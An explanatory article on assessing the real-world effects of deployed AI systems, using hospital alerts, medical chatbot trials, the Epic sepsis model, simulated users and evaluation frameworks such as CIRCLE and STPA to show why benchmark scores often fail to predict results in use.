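# Assessing the real-world effects of deployed AI systems

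## What does it mean to assess an AI system where it is used?

Assessing an artificial intelligence (AI) system where people use it, such as in a hospital ward, classroom, benefits office or bank, means finding out what they do with its outputs, how this affects them and others, and how much of that would have happened without the system. Developers test their products before release, mostly to check the quality of the outputs. Whether a correct output helps anyone is a separate question, and the methods for studying it come largely from medicine, economics and the evaluation of public programmes.

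### Models, systems, deployments and contexts

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. For present-day neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. An AI system is one or more models plus the interface, configuration and any other components that connect them to the world. The standing instructions that a company writes for its chatbot and the store of documents that the chatbot can search are therefore part of the system, not the model. AI agents, which combine a model with memory and tools to carry out tasks, are also systems. The European Commission likewise treats most agents as systems under the EU's AI Act, because they usually have some form of interface.

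In practice, people use these terms less precisely. Sun and colleagues reviewed academic and official documents and counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of them vague about the boundary between the two. That boundary can affect who is held responsible. The review cites a Chinese criminal case over the app AlienChat, in which the court blamed the app's developers for obscene output, not the maker of the underlying model, because it found that parts of the system outside the model had led the model to produce that output.

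A deployment is the use of a system in real operation, including a small-scale pilot. Its context consists of the users, their goals and tasks, the resources they have and the organisation they work in.

A hypothetical hospital buys software that reads patients' pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results and estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating suddenly and dangerously. The model is the part that turns the readings into a risk score. The system also includes the feed from the electronic record, the threshold above which a score triggers an alert, and the message that appears on a nurse's phone. The deployment is the system's use on two surgical wards at night. The context includes one nurse for every eight patients, a single doctor covering both wards, and an intensive care unit that is often full. Lowering the threshold would create a different system with the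 same model, and moving the software to a maternity ward would create a different deployment of the same system, so results from before either change may not hold after it.

### An idea from the coal mines

The idea that a technology's performance depends on the organisation around it is older than AI. Researchers call a combination of people and equipment a sociotechnical system, and usually trace the concept to studies of the British coal industry. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, studied a mechanised mining method together with the work groups that had to operate it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, credit the pair with coining the term that year. Trist himself recalled the concept emerging slightly earlier, in fieldwork that began in 1949.

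Mechanisation had split the miners' work into single tasks under close supervision, and productivity was not rising in step with the machinery. In one Yorkshire seam, however, the men had gone back to working in small groups that shared out roles and shifts among themselves. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) reports the most telling evidence, a later comparison of two Durham coal faces that had the same conditions, equipment and kind of personnel but organised work differently. Output was 25 percent higher on the face where groups ran themselves, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as high. Testing the cutting machinery alone could not have revealed these differences. This is only one comparison, and self-selection or enthusiasm may have played some part, but it shows how much the setting can affect results.

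### From an output to a change in the world

Any benefit an AI system brings to society comes through a chain of effects. The system's output informs a human decision, the decision leads to an outcome, and many such outcomes add up to wider change. Evaluators sort these effects by order. A first-order effect is the immediate output, such as an answer, a score or an alert. Second-order effects are the consequences for people and organisations when the outputs are used, and third-order effects are broader changes in a sector or society that build up from many uses. "Downstream effects" covers everything after the output.

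Some papers call these effects primary, secondary and tertiary instead, including *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluation in real settings. Papers also divide the categories differently. *CIRCLE* treats a firm's return on investment as a tertiary effect, although it concerns a single organisation, while the abstract of *Reality Check* puts changes in the whole workforce under second-order effects. It therefore helps to check which effects a writer means by "second-order effects".

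On the surgical wards, the first-order effect is the score and the alert it triggers. Evaluators can measure how many of the patients who deteriorate set off an alert, how early it comes, and how many alerts concern patients who really are in danger. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and that the system catches 16 of them (80 percent) but wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5 percent). Then only 16 of the 65 alerts, about one in four, are correct. Errors can also arise before the model computes the score. If a busy nurse enters a blood pressure reading two hours late, the score describes the patient's condition two hours earlier.

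**The nurse's decision.** The behaviour to measure here is how many minutes the nurse takes to reach the bedside after an alert, how often someone then repeats the observations, and how often the alert leads to a call to the doctor. The familiar failure is alarm fatigue. *MEWS++*, a 2020 paper on predicting deterioration with machine learning, cites evidence that staff respond more slowly as the number of alarms needing no action rises. The opposite failure is over-reliance, where nurses look less closely at patients for whom no alert has appeared. An accurate alert can also change nothing because the nurse was already worried. This could happen with CONCERN, a real warning system whose developers described their planned trial in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021). It predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses'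 own record-keeping, which tend to change when nurses watch a patient more closely, so its warnings may well be more informative to a doctor than to the nurse.

**The patient's outcome.** Calling a doctor promptly helps the patient only if the doctor is free, an intensive care bed is available and a treatment exists that works better when started sooner. The CONCERN study's outcomes were deaths in hospital, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions within 30 days. These are sensible choices, but they can be hard to interpret. An unplanned transfer, for example, may mean that staff noticed the patient's decline too late, or that they caught a decline they would otherwise have missed. The assessment should also include patients without alerts, because nurses who respond to false alarms have less time for other patients.

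If many hospitals install such alerts, managers may decide that fewer nurses can safely cover a night, or new nurses may get less practice at spotting a failing patient unaided. Evaluators could follow staffing levels, test nurses' judgement with the alert switched off, or compare death rates across a region. These effects are slow, have many other causes, and are the easiest to miss. A hospital that studies its own two wards for six months will see none of them.

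Measures taken along the chain fall into three types that health services have long distinguished: structure, process and outcome. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sets out this scheme, which is named after the physician Avedis Donabedian. Structure measures cover what a provider has, such as electronic records or enough staff. Process measures cover how people do the work, such as the time between an alert and someone reaching the bedside. Outcome measures cover the results people ultimately care about, such as survival. Process measures respond sooner than outcome measures, and a study needs fewer patients to detect a change in them. But a better process suggests that patients are better off only to the extent that the rest of the chain works.

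It does not always hold. One hospital trial compared electronic charting of vital signs with paper charting. The software was not AI, but it fed an early warning score, a simple sum of points for abnormal readings, much as the invented alert does. *Impact of Electronic Versus Paper Vital Sign Observations on Length of Stay* (2018) reported that significantly more patient episodes reached a warning score of three or above with the electronic system, but found no difference in how long staff took to escalate care or in length of stay.

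The warnings may still be useful, because incomplete use of the electronic system would have diluted any benefit in the trial. Only 79 percent of patients in the electronic group had more than four fifths of their observations recorded electronically. Survival in hospital looked better in an analysis restricted to patients whom staff had charted as planned, but not in the comparison of all patients by assigned group. The second comparison is more reliable because patients whom staff chart as planned may differ from the rest in other ways.

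### Why an impact is a difference

Suppose that deaths on the two surgical wards fall from 20 per 1,000 admissions in the year before the alert to 16 in the year after. It is tempting to say that the alert saved four lives per 1,000. But the hospital may also have hired more nurses that year, or admitted healthier patients. The alert's impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, to the same patients over the same period. Evaluators call this second, unobserved course of events the counterfactual. The before-and-after change mixes two things:

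change over time = (deaths after, with the alert − deaths after, had there been no alert) + (deaths after, had there been no alert − deaths before)

The first bracket is the impact, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. If deaths would have fallen to 17 without the alert, the alert prevented one death per 1,000, not four. Ignoring the second bracket can also make a useful alert look harmful. In a year with a severe flu season, for example, deaths might rise from 20 to 21 when they would have reached 24 without the alert.

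Nobody can observe the same patients both with and without the alert, so evaluators always have to estimate what would have happened without it, and much of their work is finding a credible comparison group. Research on early warning scores has often skipped this step. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) noted in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that most earlier studies had only compared the periods before and after a score was introduced. Other events at the same time can badly distort such comparisons, and the studies' results were inconsistent.

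The counterfactual also usually includes some existing tool or practice. British hospitals already had to use an early warning score when Bonnici and colleagues wrote, so the fair comparison for a new AI alert there would be a ward using that score, not one where nurses rely on intuition. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (updated July 2025) tells departments to record precisely what business as usual consists of before they bring in the AI. It may be too late to do this afterwards, particularly where the system replaces a judgement that nobody wrote down.

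### What each kind of evaluation can answer

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues match four kinds of evaluation to the effects each can assess. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to score and compare models. Testing and evaluation, and verification and validation, can both cover the whole system and its users. Judging by their examples, testing and evaluation compares the system with what users need, while verification and validation compares it with a specification or a vendor's claim. Programme evaluation studies whether an intervention achieves its purpose. The table follows their scheme but replaces their questions with ones about the ward alert.

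| Kind of evaluation | Effects | Where it takes place | A question about the ward alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First-order | On a computer | On past records, how often does the model flag patients who went on to deteriorate? |
| Testing and evaluation | First- and second-order | On a computer, in a laboratory or on the ward | Do nurses find the message useful, and should the hospital expect quicker responses? |
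| Verification and validation | First- and second-order | On a computer, in a laboratory or on the ward | Does the installed system catch as many cases as the vendor promised? |
| Programme evaluation | Second- and third-order | In a laboratory or on the ward | Do fewer patients die than would have died without it? |

*Reality Check*, a position paper, calls for evaluating AI systems by having people use them. Benchmarks dominate AI evaluation, and developers, buyers and regulators all rely on them. As of May 2025, when the paper was written, most benchmarks for generative AI scored single questions and answers from a static dataset. Such tests leave out how people interpret an output and act on it, which the paper describes as arguably the greatest weakness of benchmarking. Larger or harder sets of questions would not fix this, because the tests would still not involve users. (Whether benchmark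 scores actually mislead about results in use is an empirical question, with its own evidence.) One method the paper recommends is field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of participants use a system over several sessions while evaluators record what they do. Another is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Since no institution existed to do this on a large scale, the paper proposes shared testing hubs that draw on universities, companies and civil society.

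The diagnosis is hard to dispute, and the British guidance makes a similar distinction, calling technical tests crucial but leaving them out of its definition of impact evaluation. The proposed remedy is less certain. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they allow a hospital to rule out a poor model before any patient depends on it. Field studies are slow and expensive, as the paper acknowledges, and it presents no trial showing that organisations with such evidence go on to make better decisions. A follow-up from the same research programme, *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), describes a test environment that tracks how effects accumulate as panel members return to it for repeated tasks. This is closer to real use than a list of questions, but unlike hospital staff, panel members working through a scenario do not have a ward of other patients to look after.

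Programme evaluation, in the bottom row of the table, has the most ambitious aims and is the hardest to carry out. One of the authors' examples is evaluating how productivity gains from AI will transform different kinds of employment over time. An evaluator can compare wards that have an alert with wards that do not, but once a technology has spread through a whole economy, hardly anyone remains unaffected to serve as a comparison. The authors also acknowledge that results from even thousands of participants do not automatically support conclusions about society. Claims about third-order effects therefore rely much more on modelling and inference than claims about a ward, a school or a firm. Even at that smaller scale, the evidence is at an early stage. As of July 2025, the British guidance reported that few impact evaluations of AI in government had taken place.

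## When do test scores fail to predict results in use?

Test scores tend to mislead when the test gives a system information that users would have to supply themselves, or when it ends before anyone has to act on the output. In a randomised experiment on medical advice, the models on their own could nearly always name a condition that might explain a patient's symptoms, but most people who consulted them could not.

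### Medical advice with and without a user

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind their choice.

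The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups contributed 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions directly. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. Participants using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group, which was not given a chatbot, chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming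 a relevant condition.

### Where the correct answers were lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations. This was well below their scores when tested alone, but about twice the rate at which participants named one in their final answers.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
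| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ scored lowest of the three models when tested alone and highest in conversation. The differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, but someone who chose a model by its score when tested alone would have gained nothing.

To understand the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others with a scenario about a bleed around the brain described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in similar words, but only one added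 that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models caused some of the failures. In two transcripts, a model gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model expanded on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

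The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, was larger. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so shorter lists had fewer chances to match. But a patient who hears one correct suggestion among several wrong ones still has to decide which to take seriously. In the transcripts, two participants justified their decisions by treating the model as if it were a person, one of them remarking that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others noticed that the model had gone wrong and corrected it. Thirty transcripts are enough to identify such behaviour but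 too few to show how common it is.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. They first scored the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60 percent needed to pass, but their exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a score above 80 percent went with a result below 20 percent. Some of the exam scores are rough, because only six questions dealt with tinnitus and ten with the bleed around the brain. This would weaken any correlation, but it would not explain gaps of 60 points.

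In the other test, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted one of the three models about a given scenario. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions the two groups' scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they provide no evidence that the simulation predicts how people will do.

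Simulated users, a common way to test AI agents, can also be misleading outside medicine. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, examined τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the role on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators supplied complete information early, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly, whereas people objected. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. Models with greater general ability were not reliably better at imitating users.

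*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. Evaluators therefore cannot correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users were also the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent could pass a simulated test and still serve those customers badly.

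Simulation can be improved with data from real users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) gave its simulators profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, and the simulators' ratings of assistants then correlated at 0.7 with human ratings in maths tutoring and document writing. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) trained a simulator on real conversations in which people used a chatbot to answer exam questions, which raised the correlation between the simulator's accuracy and real users' accuracy by more than 0.2. Because both methods need data from real users, simulation can extend a study with people but cannot replace the first such study.

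### Why scores and results diverge

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. Results can differ because the users differ. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 77.5 percent of students' first-choice diagnoses were correct with an LLM, against 32.4 percent without one. This result is far better than the British public's, probably in part because medical students know which symptoms to report and can tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one. A developer could cite either study accurately and still give a false impression of how the other group would fare.

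Even a test that involves the right people may be unlike real use. Its ecological validity is how closely its tasks, materials and conditions resemble those that users face. Exam questions about patients fall short because the question writers have already selected and ordered the facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing work the preformulation gap and notes that doctors close it by taking a patient's history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history were enough for the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that begins with the completed history therefore leaves out much of what a doctor does. Real messages also vary in wording, and according to *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), even strong models changed their advice on how urgently a patient needed care when the wording changed in clinically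 irrelevant ways.

Tests also omit workflow, including delays like the late blood pressure reading on the surgical wards, and how far people rely on a system's outputs. People may over-rely on a system by accepting wrong outputs, or under-rely on it by disregarding right ones. Either can make their accuracy differ from the system's. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse in both conditions than the AI did alone. People can also raise accuracy. In the *ChatBench* conversations, users sometimes recognised mistakes in a model's reasoning.

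Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on a test score, for example by buying a system or letting patients use it. A benchmark may measure medical knowledge well and still have poor consequential validity if a hospital causes harm by treating the score as evidence that patients will get good advice.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

These problems predate chatbots. Several of them appeared in a hospital model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, built the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

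The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct.

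The move to a new hospital explains only part of the drop from 0.83 to 0.63, because the Michigan researchers also changed what counted as success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by flagging patients staff have already begun to treat. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and removed scores calculated after a clinician had acted.

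Even so, the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

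In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. Epic's own tests had found 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures did predict accuracy elsewhere. Local adjustment may be the reason, but all four health systems had adjusted the model, so the study cannot show how it would have performed without adjustment.

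Other properties carried over less well. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. Even with the right threshold, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Workflow also limited the model, because its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, and these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

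The model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff its scores. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they applied. Under the definition used to train it, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff first ordered a lactate test, often a sign that staff already suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues saw a much smaller drop in a similar check. Neither study shows whether the alerts help patients, which clinical trials would need to test.

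The old model also illustrates consequential validity. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using it.

### Newer models and better tests

The strongest objection to Bean and colleagues' study is that the models it tested are old. They collected their data between August and October 2024, about sixteen months before publication, and all three models have since been replaced. They describe their results as a lower bound, but they doubt that higher benchmark scores will automatically lead to better results with users. The study also used scenarios about common conditions, with participants who were not actually ill.

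Evidence from a newer model suggests that better design can partly fix the first problem, where users leave out important information. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. All of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but some used a version with minimal instructions and others used one instructed to ask about their situation, explain what to expect and suggest questions for the doctor. A benchmark of the model alone would have given both versions the same score, but 73.8 percent of people felt prepared after using the version with fuller instructions, compared with 57.0 percent of those who used the other version.

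The study, by Google's own researchers, measured how prepared people felt, so it cannot show whether they understood their condition any better. Participants returned surveys for only 460 of the 866 conversations. Clinicians also preferred the conversations with fuller instructions, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings. Evaluators who rely on expert review of transcripts may therefore miss whether a conversation was useful to the person in it.

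*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. However, clinicians working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

Some benchmark results may be too pessimistic. One widely reported study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. The study required a one-letter answer and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with different formats in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). In one experiment on an asthma case, three of five models picked the letter for emergency care in at most 24 percent of trials, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer freely.

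A second experiment found the opposite effect. On the four cases behind the original headline, six models underestimated urgency in 17 percent of answers in the original format and 50 percent in free text. Every free-text answer scored as a failure recommended same-day care, which the scoring scale counted as too slow. The original 51.6 percent pooled many variants of each case, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. The experiments did not involve users, so they cannot show which format is closest to real results, but they show that a failure rate can depend heavily on the answer format.

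A more realistic format can make a benchmark more useful with little extra effort. In Chang and colleagues' study, people worked with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b on questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. When the models worked alone and had to answer with a single letter, their accuracy differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer in free text cut this difference to 10 points. Free-text scores were still a poor predictor of how much better one model would be for users. GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them.

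Tests without users are more informative for narrow systems than for general-purpose ones. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue in *Contextual Evaluation of AI* that for a narrow task, such as reading handwritten digits, evaluators can collect test data from the new setting and get a fair idea of how the system will do there. The sepsis model is closer to this case, since a hospital can run it silently on its own patients before switching on the alerts. No sample could cover everything people might ask of a general-purpose language model, or what each of them would count as a good answer. Doshi-Velez and Glassman conclude that a poor result in advance is a reason to doubt such a model, but that a good one does not justify confidence in it. This may be slightly too strong. The free-text scores in *ChatBench* had a question-by-question correlation of about 0.45 with users' accuracy, which is useful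 for deciding which models to try with people first but far too weak to replace the trial.

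## How do evaluators decide what to measure in a given setting?

Evaluators choose measures after identifying the decision an organisation has to make and what the people involved hope or fear will happen. The research programme behind *Reality Check* calls this work context specification. It turns a general worry, such as staff trusting a system too much, into a named concept with signs that evaluators can observe and count. Researchers have described the method in detail but hardly tested it, and no study appears to show that organisations make better decisions when they use it.

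### From a worry to a measure

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical railway operator that wants AI to help it hire operations controllers. The system ranks applicants and includes a chatbot that human resources staff can ask about them. The operator has 1,000 employees and hires under time pressure across 20 regions.

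The evaluators begin by asking people what matters to them. They should hear from those who decide on the deployment, those who will use the system or be accountable for its results, and those it could help or harm, including the applicants. Policies and process maps show how hiring is supposed to work, but evaluators have to learn about shortcuts and time pressure from staff because documents rarely mention them. Holmes and colleagues suggest that a language model could summarise the documents, or serve as a lightweight substitute when consulting people directly is difficult. Simulated users have performed poorly in other tests, which is a reason to be wary of substituting a model for people.

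The evaluators then turn the answers into constructs, which are named concepts that nobody can observe directly. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff?" becomes a question about productivity, and a question about who benefits and who takes on new risks becomes one about fairness. The evaluators still have to define each construct precisely, because one name can cover several problems. One concern in the example is that employees will over-rely on the tool and lose critical skills. They might accept a wrong ranking today, or be unable to judge an application unaided next year, and these problems need different evidence.

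Evaluators connect a construct to observable signs by describing a linking mechanism, a plausible path from the system's behaviour, through people's use of it, to an outcome. For example, hurried screeners may trust the top-ranked names by default, and a chatbot summary may influence their view of an applicant before they open the application. Evaluators could therefore check how often screeners override the ranking and in which direction, what they read first, and whether anyone records the overrides.

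Holmes and colleagues leave the final measures to the next stage of the evaluation. Choosing them is hard because the same number can have opposite explanations. Suppose screeners override the system on 4 of 200 applications, and experienced controllers judge the same applications independently. If the controllers find only those four mistakes, the screeners caught every one. If the controllers find 40, the screeners missed at least 36. The override rate is 2 percent in both cases, so it cannot measure over-reliance without an independent check on the rankings.

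The operator also needs a threshold, such as the share of mistakes that screeners must catch before the system goes into use. Choosing it is a judgement based on how much harm a mistake does and how many mistakes the present hiring process makes. The operator should set the threshold before seeing any results. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, points out that a deployer could otherwise choose a margin that favours approval.

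### The six stages of CIRCLE

*CIRCLE*, by Schwartz and colleagues, starts with context specification and extends the process through testing and monitoring. The name stands for Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Each stage produces a document that is used in the next. The running example is the worry that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a classroom chatbot.

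| Stage | What evaluators do | Output | In the classroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask what matters and define constructs | Context brief | Define over-reliance as teachers and pupils deferring their own judgement to the chatbot |
| Identify | Choose methods, scenarios and participants | Evaluation design plan | Plan to look for changes in how people review content and make decisions |
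| Represent | Run trials with people, alongside automated tests | Evaluation execution plan | Recruit teachers from different schools, with different seniority and experience of AI |
| Compare | Connect what happened to the constructs | Findings synthesis report | Observe how often teachers review quizzes that the chatbot wrote |
| Learn | Discuss the findings with those who must act on them | Stakeholder insights brief | Help teachers decide what to do differently |
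| Extend | Watch for changes after the evaluation | Continuous monitoring plan | Follow reliance and learning among pupils and across classrooms, schools and the district |

The quiz reviews give the evaluators something to count:

review rate = AI-made quizzes the teacher checked for required content before use ÷ all AI-made quizzes the teacher used

A teacher who used 40 such quizzes in a term and checked 30 has a review rate of 75 percent. This process measure doesn't show how carefully the teacher checked, so Schwartz and colleagues combine it with pupils' quiz results, chatbot transcripts and records of what the teacher did next. The review rate also doesn't capture the other part of the original worry, pupils' reliance on the chatbot. Evaluators need a separate measure for that, such as how often pupils hand in the chatbot's answer unchanged.

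Evaluators define metrics in the second stage but finalise them in the fourth, after the trials, which is risky because they could choose whichever measure gives a favourable result. *CIRCLE* does require them to document any departures from the plan. A school would reduce the risk further by fixing its main indicator and threshold before the trials and treating later additions as exploratory.

### Tracing effects forward

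Evaluators can use a theory of change to show how one effect leads to another, which a list of constructs does not do. A theory of change sets out how an intervention should produce its intended result and what has to be true at each step. For the chatbot, the steps might be that it drafts quizzes, teachers save time, they spend that time with pupils who are struggling, and those pupils learn more. Writing this down exposes the weak steps. For instance, teachers may spend the saved time checking quizzes instead.

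In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues make the theory of change the first step of context specification and ask stakeholders to help identify counterfactuals. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends a similar tool, the programme logic model, for systems that predict things about people. The logic model traces the path from an organisation's resources through its decisions to its policy goals. Because the resources include everything needed to build and maintain the predictive system, evaluators can ask whether the result is worth those resources.

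The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* also calls for a full theory of change. A theory of change is weakest on side effects, since people usually build it around the result they want. In a passage quoted in Civil Service World's *Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools*, the guidance says that identifying every risk and unintended effect may be harder for AI projects.

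A causal diagram makes more room for them. Each arrow in it stands for a claim that one thing directly affects another, and the diagram includes unwanted branches and causes outside the project. Overworked teachers, for example, may both use the chatbot more and check its quizzes less. Evaluators who do not record workload could then blame the chatbot for what is partly an effect of tiredness. In the railway example, one chain might be:

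the ranking rewards the wrong skills → hurried screeners interview only the top-ranked applicants → the operator hires controllers who handle disruption badly → passengers wait longer

A branch leaves the chain at the second step:

hurried screeners interview only the top-ranked applicants → better-suited applicants lose the job without an interview

Neither the passengers nor the applicants use the system, so a survey of HR staff would miss both groups. Evaluators could instead ask experienced controllers to assess a random sample of the rejected applications. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of harm to outsiders, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

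Hazard analysis starts from the other end, with the harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, has four steps, shown here for the chatbot:

1. Define the losses that people would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss might be that pupils fail to learn required material, and the hazard that a class works from quizzes that leave it out.
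2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they get. The teacher instructs the chatbot and approves its quizzes, and sees the pupils' marks.
3. Find control actions that could be unsafe. Here, the teacher approves a quiz without checking it.
4. Work out why that might happen. The teacher is busy, and the marks look good because the quiz tests only what it covers.

The fourth step reveals a problem that the review rate would not. The teacher gets feedback mainly from the chatbot's own quizzes, so good marks can hide the gap. Nothing in this scenario has malfunctioned. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. The losses need not be physical. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, counts loss of fairness among them.

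### Cascades inside a system

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascading effects" to mean the ways the components of an AI system, often run by different companies, change one another's inputs and behaviour before anything reaches the user. This is narrower than the effects that spread through society, which the term might suggest.

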